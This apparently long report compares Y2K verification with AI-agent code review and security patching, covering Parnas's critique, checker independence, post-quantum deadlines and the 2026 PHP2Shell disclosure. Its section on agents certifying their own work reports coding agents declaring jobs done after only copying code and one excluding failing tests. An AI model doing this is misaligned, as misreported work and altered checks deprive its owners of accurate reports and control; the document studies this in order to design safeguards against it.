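David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on software design, doubted that the inspectors knew what to look for. In his column on Y2K inspections in Communications of the ACM, he listed ten false beliefs he had heard from programmers and engineers who claimed to have solved a Y2K problem.

A system without a clock can still have a Y2K problem, because it may receive dates from another system and pass them on. Software that doesn't need dates can have one too, because programmers may have built it from older parts that process them. An inspector who mistakenly believed that such systems were safe could fill in a checklist honestly ("Does the system contain a clock? No.") and clear a faulty system.

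Parnas's deeper objection to testers relying on a planned list of critical dates was that "programmers who overlook a situation or event may also fail to test it." A programmer who forgot the leap day will probably leave 29 February out of the test dates too. He was just as critical of the word lists that companies used to search for dates, which seemed to depend on every programmer speaking only English and never misspelling a word.

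He also asked why anyone should trust the repairs when many of the same programmers had written the faulty code. Phil Carrai of McCabe & Associates similarly told Route Fifty that the answers he heard about how companies decided they had finished were far more subjective than they should be.

Parnas gave no count of bad inspections, and the rollover went better than his column might have led a reader to expect, though he had also been sceptical of the predictions of disaster. His point about overlooked situations holds however many systems failed, and it applies to any checker who thinks like the code's author.

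### Agents that certify their own work

A coding agent's final message on a job is a form of self-certification, but agents sometimes end a job without finishing the work. Some agents in Hong and colleagues' study had only copied or wrapped the old code, and one in FreshBrew had excluded two failing tests.

An owner can ask for the evidence behind an agent's closing message, as the Commerce inspectors did with a bureau's claim. This evidence could include the commands the agent ran and their full output. The program that runs the agent should save this record, because an agent that reports unfinished work as done could also misdescribe its tests.

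### Whether one model can check another

An honest checker can still make the same mistakes as the author, just as the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested often failed on the same inputs. Adding more reviewers may therefore not help. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 20 of which come from a misunderstanding common to similar models. A reviewer of the same kind catches 90 per cent of the other 80 but misses all 20 shared errors, and so would any further reviewers of that kind.

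- One reviewer leaves 20 + 8 = 28 errors.
- A second reviewer of the same kind leaves 20 + 0.8, or about 21.
- If the second check is instead a different method that catches only half of all errors, shared or not, it leaves 14.

The weaker method does better because it does not share the blind spot. Adding a third or fourth reviewer of the same kind as the first two could never bring the total below 20. In practice nobody knows how many errors reviewers share, and the number will vary with the task and the models. But an owner can get some idea by comparing what two kinds of check find. If an attack test keeps exposing flaws that three AI reviewers approved, adding a fourth reviewer is a poor use of resources.

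Using a model from another company may help somewhat. Running the program, or comparing it with independent software as Alquwayfili did with OpenSSL, probably helps more, because the result does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the code.

An agent can usefully review code written by another agent running the same model, since agents can often recognise flaws that they have copied into their own code. A reviewer has different instructions, and an agent that is no longer trying to finish a feature may notice what it ignored while writing. Such a review will catch many careless mistakes, and it fails mostly where the model never understood the requirement.

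### Why AI checkers are still worth having

AI can remove the worst limitation of Y2K verification, which was that auditors could examine only a small part of the work. An AI checker can read every changed line and every file that uses it, then repeat the check after the next change, so it would not have to stop at seven of 12 bureaus. The Social Security tool had the same advantage but looked only for date errors, whereas a language model can look for many kinds of flaw.

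The owner also doesn't have to trust the checker's opinion. As with Hong and colleagues' agent-written tests, the owner can require every objection to come with a runnable counterexample, such as an input that makes the new program reveal another customer's record. An ordinary program then runs the counterexample to test whether it works, so a confused or dishonest checker can't get good code rejected.

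The rule gives no such protection when the checker finds nothing. The code may be sound, or the checker may have missed a flaw or hardly looked. Lieberman expected the same difficulty with Y2K tests. He told Congress that he fully anticipated numerous "glitches", and that if none turned up, people might question how rigorous the tests had been.

An owner can estimate how many flaws a checker misses by planting known ones. If engineers hide 20 flaws in a copy of the code and the checker finds 18, it probably catches about 90 per cent of flaws of that kind. If it finds all 20, it could still be missing as many as 14 per cent, since a checker with that miss rate would find all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The planted flaws have to resemble real ones, including those that come from a misunderstood requirement, or the test will overstate the checker's accuracy.

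Some objections can't be backed by a counterexample. A weak random number generator may produce output that looks fine in any short test, and a missing log entry harms nobody until someone has to investigate a break-in. For such objections, the owner needs a written argument and someone who can judge it. This takes much longer than running a test, so the owner should reserve it for properties that no test can show.

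### What independence requires

A checker needs its own evidence. The Navy's checklist recorded what the programme office believed about its own connections, so it could not show that the belief was wrong. Argonne wrote its own test plans. An AI checker should likewise start from the original security requirement and the code, in a new session, without the author's explanation of why the change is correct. It should write its own tests and build the software itself. The owner should also give it the inventory to check, because the treaty system's testers had received an incomplete list of connections.

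The author and the checker also need separate incentives. An AI checker's training or instructions can favour approval even though it has no career to protect. A checker told to "get this upgrade through review" has the same goal as the author. The owner could instead judge the checker by how many planted and confirmed flaws it finds, and have it report to whoever will deal with a break-in. Lieberman wanted a similar change among military managers, who tended to seek perfect scores. He told Congress that finding code that was still not fixed was "a victory, not a defeat, for the testing process". Rewarding an AI checker for every objection would produce many false ones, which is another reason to require counterexamples.

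Finally, the agent that writes the code must not be able to alter the checks on it. An agent that can change the tests, the review instructions or the record of results can hide a failure, whether it means to deceive or only to get past an obstacle. CodeMeepo protected its tests from its agents. The same protection should cover the settings that determine which tests run, since an agent can exclude a test without editing it. The simplest method is to keep the tests, instructions, results and settings on a separate machine that the agent's account can't write to.

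The certificate also has to apply to one exact version of the software. An owner can record a cryptographic hash of the code that the checker examined and refuse to release anything with a different hash. If an agent then changes even one character, the hash no longer matches and the software goes back to the checker. Rechecking after every edit would have been a burden in 1999, when the Social Security Administration had to recertify each application that it corrected, but an AI checker may need only minutes.

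## What a deadline does to the work

Every recheck takes time, and Y2K teams worked to an unusual deadline that no official could postpone. Everyone knew the date years ahead, and it was the same for every organisation, so partners could plan joint tests around it. It also hadn't been picked by an opponent to catch people unprepared.

A few systems had to handle dates in 2000 before the new year. GAO reports that in Britain, card terminals that checked dates four days ahead began to fail in the last days of 1999. The fault affected about 5 per cent of bank-supplied terminals and was largely over by the morning of 30 December.

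### How managers used the date

OMB could not move the 1 January 2000 deadline, but it could set earlier ones for agencies. In December 1997 it moved the date by which agencies had to put repaired systems into service from November 1999 to March 1999. That gave them nine months to spare instead of about one.

Federal agencies needed the months between the new deadline, 31 March 1999, and the end of the year. In a December 1998 Route Fifty article, Representative Horn estimated that nearly a third of the government's mission-critical systems would miss the deadline. GAO reported that ten of the 24 major agencies were still unfinished in mid-May. The FAA planned to finish by 30 June, three months late. With a November 1999 deadline, the same delay would have lasted into February 2000.

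A milestone also needs a clear definition. The FAA's administrator told Congress in September 1998 that the agency had renovated 99 per cent of its key systems, but critics disputed the figure. An FAA spokesman explained that the agency counted a system as renovated once programmers had repaired it, whereas OMB also expected it to be tested and in service.

Agencies had ranked their own systems, but a single benefit could depend on several agencies, the states and private firms. In March 1999, 11 months after GAO recommended setting priorities across the government, OMB therefore named 42 high-impact programmes, including food stamps, Medicare and weather forecasting. It later added a 43rd, the national crime database. Each programme had a lead agency, which had to bring the partners together and make sure that each partner had an adequate plan.

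As the date approached, managers tried to stop people from changing systems that already worked. In May 1999, OMB told agencies to allow only absolutely necessary changes, because other changes could introduce faults into certified systems and take staff away from Y2K work. At least six agencies restricted changes or planned to.

OMB also required agencies to submit outline contingency plans by 15 June 1999, and several organisations later used theirs. When a bank could not receive Medicare payment files electronically, the contractors sent them on diskettes by overnight mail until the bank fixed the fault. At least $50 million in payments arrived a day late. Florida and Kentucky had given unemployed people paper claim forms in advance, so those whose telephone claims failed could post the forms instead.

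Guam missed the deadline for the systems behind its food stamps, Medicaid and several other programmes, but reported that staff had successfully processed the work by hand. This is good evidence for contingency plans, although Guam is small and a large state might not have managed its workload on paper.

Agencies put people in place for the weekend before anything had gone wrong. John Koskinen of the President's Council said that every federal emergency centre was operating on 1 January. Staff checked the doors and other equipment in government buildings and found some faulty access controls. The Social Security Administration was already planning for what it called "Day 1" more than a year earlier.

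### What the date cost

The 24 agencies' combined estimate of their Y2K costs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $5.0 billion in May 1998 and $8.7 billion in May 1999. The health department's estimate grew twelvefold, from $91 million to $1.1 billion. These totals are rough. Nine agencies had not tracked their actual Y2K costs separately through 1998, and OMB's total for May 1999 was $688 million lower than the sum of the agencies' reports. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000), a retrospective in a project managers' magazine, gives OMB's later estimate that the government had spent $8.34 billion.

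Much of the late increase in spending paid for checking. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, and 24 organisations asked for some of it to cover outreach or independent verification that they had not planned for. The Defense Department received $935 million by May 1999. It planned to spend about $525 million on testing, $262 million on contingency planning and $148 million on operational evaluations, leaving almost nothing to repair code. But in several cases, agencies used emergency money to make up for cuts to budgets that had also covered other work.

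Agencies also put off other work to meet the deadline. The agency that ran Medicare delayed all or part of seven provisions of a 1997 budget law because they required changes to systems it was repairing. The tax agency warned Congress that 28 provisions of a reform bill could disrupt its Y2K work, and Congress postponed 13 of them. The State Department stopped developing systems unrelated to Y2K. GAO could not say what all the delayed projects would cost.

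GAO listed computer security among the needs that had kept growing in the meantime. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) found significant security weaknesses at 22 of the largest federal agencies, but no deadline forced agencies to fix them. Koskinen thought the lack of a deadline made security easier to fund, because agencies could plan for continuing work in their normal budgets. A senior official on the federal technology chiefs' council disagreed, saying agencies would have serious problems without extra money like the Y2K fund. Both could be right, since continuing work is easier to plan for but also easier to put off.

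### Four kinds of security deadline

Security work has deadlines too, but few of them resemble 1 January 2000.

| Deadline | Who sets it | Does the system's owner know it? | What happens when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or policy date | A government or standards body | Yes, often years ahead | The owner breaks a rule, but the software keeps running |
| Technical expiry | Whoever issued the certificate or key | Yes, to the second | Other software refuses to connect |
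| Planned disclosure of a flaw | The finder and the software's maintainers | Usually not | Attackers learn about the flaw |
| An attack | The attacker | No | Theft or damage, perhaps unnoticed |

The deadlines for moving to post-quantum encryption are policy choices. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find their old encryption and plan its replacement by 2028, complete the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under a European Union roadmap from June 2025, member states should begin by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and protect as many others as feasible by 2035. In the United States, a 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the goal, and NIST proposed in a 2024 draft to disallow the main vulnerable algorithms after that year.

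These timetables include early milestones, which were the best feature of the Y2K programme. But a government can extend the deadlines, and an organisation that misses one will see no failure the next day.

A certificate's expiry date resembles the Y2K date more closely. The certificate contains the date, browsers enforce it automatically and an engineer can test for it by setting a clock forward. Unlike the Y2K date, it recurs. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a body of browser makers and certificate issuers, voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate in steps from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. An owner with 1,000 certificates would then have to make about 7,800 renewals a year (1,000 × 365 ÷ 47). Nobody can run a Y2K-style campaign for each renewal, so the owner has to automate the job and watch for failures.

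In planned disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maintainers prepare a patch, and the two agree on a day to publish it. The maintainers finish their work by that day, but the people who run the software can only start installing the patch then. They need to install it before attackers, who can study the patch as soon as it is public, work out how to exploit the flaw. A leak can also force the patch to be published early.

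### Harm before the date

Because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, a post-quantum upgrade can come too late even if an organisation finishes it before a capable quantum computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three numbers:

- *x* is how many years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is how many years the upgrade will take.
- *z* is how many years remain until someone has a capable quantum computer.

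If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the organisation will send some data that an eavesdropper can read while it still matters.

Suppose a hospital needs eight years to upgrade and the machine arrives in 15. Medical records that must stay secret for 20 years are already at risk, because 20 + 8 is greater than 15, and records sent today will still be sensitive when the machine arrives. Appointment details that matter for five years are safe, because 5 + 8 is less than 15. The hospital should therefore upgrade the connections that carry medical records first. Meeting a 2035 policy date would not protect records it had already sent.

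Nobody knows *z*, which makes this much harder to plan than Y2K. The British card terminals also failed early, but their owners could work out exactly when by subtracting four days from 1 January 2000.

Digital signatures are usually less urgent to replace than encryption. An attacker can't forge one until a quantum computer can break the old method, so replacing that method before then is enough. The exception is equipment, such as some industrial controllers, that will stay in use for decades and can't switch to a new method of checking signatures. Its owner has to choose a quantum-resistant method when buying it.

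### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, shows how a planned disclosure can go wrong. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data that PHP would later treat as valid. In some common setups, an attacker could use this flaw to run code on the server without logging in. In the second, an error could leave PHP using memory from an earlier request.

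A developer had found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, and the security team drew up several possible repairs. Each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to a great many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, feared choosing wrongly and knew of no practical attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

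The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Repairing it then became the Foundation's top priority. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and the team published the patches the next day. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), a developer submitted the final changes at 6.30 a.m. after four hours' sleep.

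*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches were released. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes owners spending the day trying to find out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. Some European governments took servers offline.

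By 30 October, the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction, much as sceptics asked about Y2K. Unlike in Y2K, people were trying to exploit the fault before the repair came out. That justifies urgency, though it doesn't show how many sites attackers would have taken over if owners had moved more slowly.

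The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November fixes included one for a gap in the October patches. Within days, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. The difficulty of the fault is at least as likely an explanation as the leak, since the team had worked on the repair for ten weeks and released it only a day early.

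### The outages of November 2026

The following month, failures at several large organisations led people to ask whether the rush to patch was now breaking things. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the official explanations:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix first installed in the summer |
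| 13 November | FAA | Flights across the country, for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. United Airlines and Marriott, which had failures of their own that month, said the same.

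Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had "not come back up" after the patching that followed the PHP alert. Several other sources agreed, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, as did a person familiar with the outage quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

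This is good evidence that patching caused the outage, but not that haste did. The outage happened almost four weeks after the PHP release, and nobody has said publicly how the NSA tested the change.

Explanations that cover all the outages have much less support. Hendrix and Faler say the cluster suggests that the rush to patch is breaking things. Updates did contribute to the outages at Microsoft and Apple, but companies update software for many reasons, and Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of neglected maintenance and underinvestment.

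The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that someone in the technology industry had told him AI was responsible for the outages. *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* (Tangermann, 2026) reports his claim alongside denials from Microsoft and the FAA. None of the official explanations mentions a coding agent, so the outages are not evidence about how well agents repair software.

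### Whether AI removes the labour shortage

Y2K managers struggled to find people who could edit old code. The government let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay and give scarce specialists a retention allowance of up to 10 per cent of their salary, or 25 per cent with special approval. Young, who managed Y2K projects for most of three years, describes companies reassigning employees from other work to Y2K repairs. Some contracting firms stopped taking orders because they already had too many or could not finish in time.

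OMB said afterwards that automated tools had removed the worry about a shortage of programmers, but Young says such tools usually fell short of their advertising and created more manual work than companies had planned for. Today's coding agents can do far more than the tools OMB and Young describe, and an organisation no longer needs a retired COBOL programmer for every old program.

Young estimated that testing took between 50 and 80 per cent of the effort in Y2K repair, so editing was never most of the job. If agents had done everything else instantly but left the testing unchanged, the same staff could have handled at most twice as many projects. Agents can also write and run tests, so the real saving could be greater, but they can't make a business partner available for a joint test.

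PHP's security team, a small group of volunteers and contractors, is limited by how many reports its members can check. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, it published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause. But according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, a member must read each report and try to reproduce it before it gets a verdict.

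People also send the project more proposed code changes, many of them useful, and these need review too. The Foundation hired another developer to help with the backlog (Barron 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). In the two years before October, the main difficulty for PHP's developers was choosing between possible repairs. A coding agent could have written all of the repairs in an afternoon, but somebody would still have had to decide which programs it was acceptable to break.

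Bank of America's 1,000 contractors are further evidence that AI can increase the demand for labour. The number doesn't show whether they were writing, testing or installing patches, so it is weak evidence of which step limits the work. Google's test-library migration provides more specific evidence, because engineers had to restrict how much code the model generated each week so that reviewers could keep up.

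Writing correct patches may still be part of the problem. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them, and many of the patches in PatchBench were incomplete. Still, the shortage is now mostly of people who can decide what to change, check the result and get it installed, rather than people who can edit code. An organisation planning an AI-run upgrade should work out how many reviewers and test environments it has before deciding how many agents to use.

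### Which practices still work

Early milestones suit post-quantum upgrades and other work with a deadline set by policy. To make them useful, an organisation has to attach its own consequence to each one. For example, it could refuse to renew a supplier's contract after 2030 unless the product supports the new encryption. One of Young's clients did this for Y2K. Its 1998 contract renewal set test dates and gave it the right to leave if Young's company missed them.

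Ranking works for every kind of deadline, but a security list goes out of date, unlike a Y2K list, which stayed useful until the date passed. GAO warned in 1999 that risks and priorities would keep changing, so organisations would have to repeat their inventories and rankings. They should rank encryption upgrades by how long the data must stay secret, and fixes for newly disclosed flaws by whether attackers can reach the system and are already using the flaw.

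Contingency plans may matter more than they did in 2000, because the owner doesn't know when they will be needed. The fallback also has to be secure. Guam could return to paper without creating a new danger, but a company that switches its old encryption back on when the new method fails has undone the upgrade. A safer plan might be to close the service for a few hours or move customers to a separate system.

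Extra staff on the day make sense when the date is known, as with a planned disclosure or a large change of certificates. An attack can come on any day, so the owner needs people on call all year and a practised way to install an urgent patch. The October scramble to find out who was running PHP is a good reason to find this out in advance.

Limits on change are the hardest Y2K practice to carry over to security upgrades. A Y2K freeze protected working systems from new faults while the date problem got no worse, but a freeze on security patches leaves known flaws open while attackers learn to use them. An organisation can still freeze optional changes as long as it can release urgent patches quickly, and doing so matters more now that agents can produce optional changes so easily.

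### When to delay a patch

Delaying a patch is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to test it and the testing reduces the risk by more than the wait adds. Suppose a rushed patch has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $2 million outage, three days of testing would reduce that chance to 1 per cent, and a break-in would cost $10 million. Testing would reduce the expected cost of an outage by $80,000, so the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.8 percentage points.

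- Testing saves (0.05 − 0.01) × $2 million = $80,000 on average.
- If the chance of a break-in is *q* per day, three days' delay costs about 3 × *q* × $10 million.
- The two are equal when *q* is about 0.27 per cent, or one chance in 375 each day.

Below that rate, the late change is riskier than the known flaw, and the owner should test first. Most flaws fall well below it because attackers never use them. In late October, when attackers were trying the flaw on a large scale, a public PHP server was probably well above it. The owner of a payment system might reach a different answer from the owner of a small shop's website, because an outage or a break-in would cost the payment system's owner far more.

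Sometimes the owner can avoid both risks for a while by blocking the route an attacker would use or disconnecting the system. The European governments that took servers offline accepted a definite but limited loss of service, which gave their engineers time to install the patch and check that it worked.
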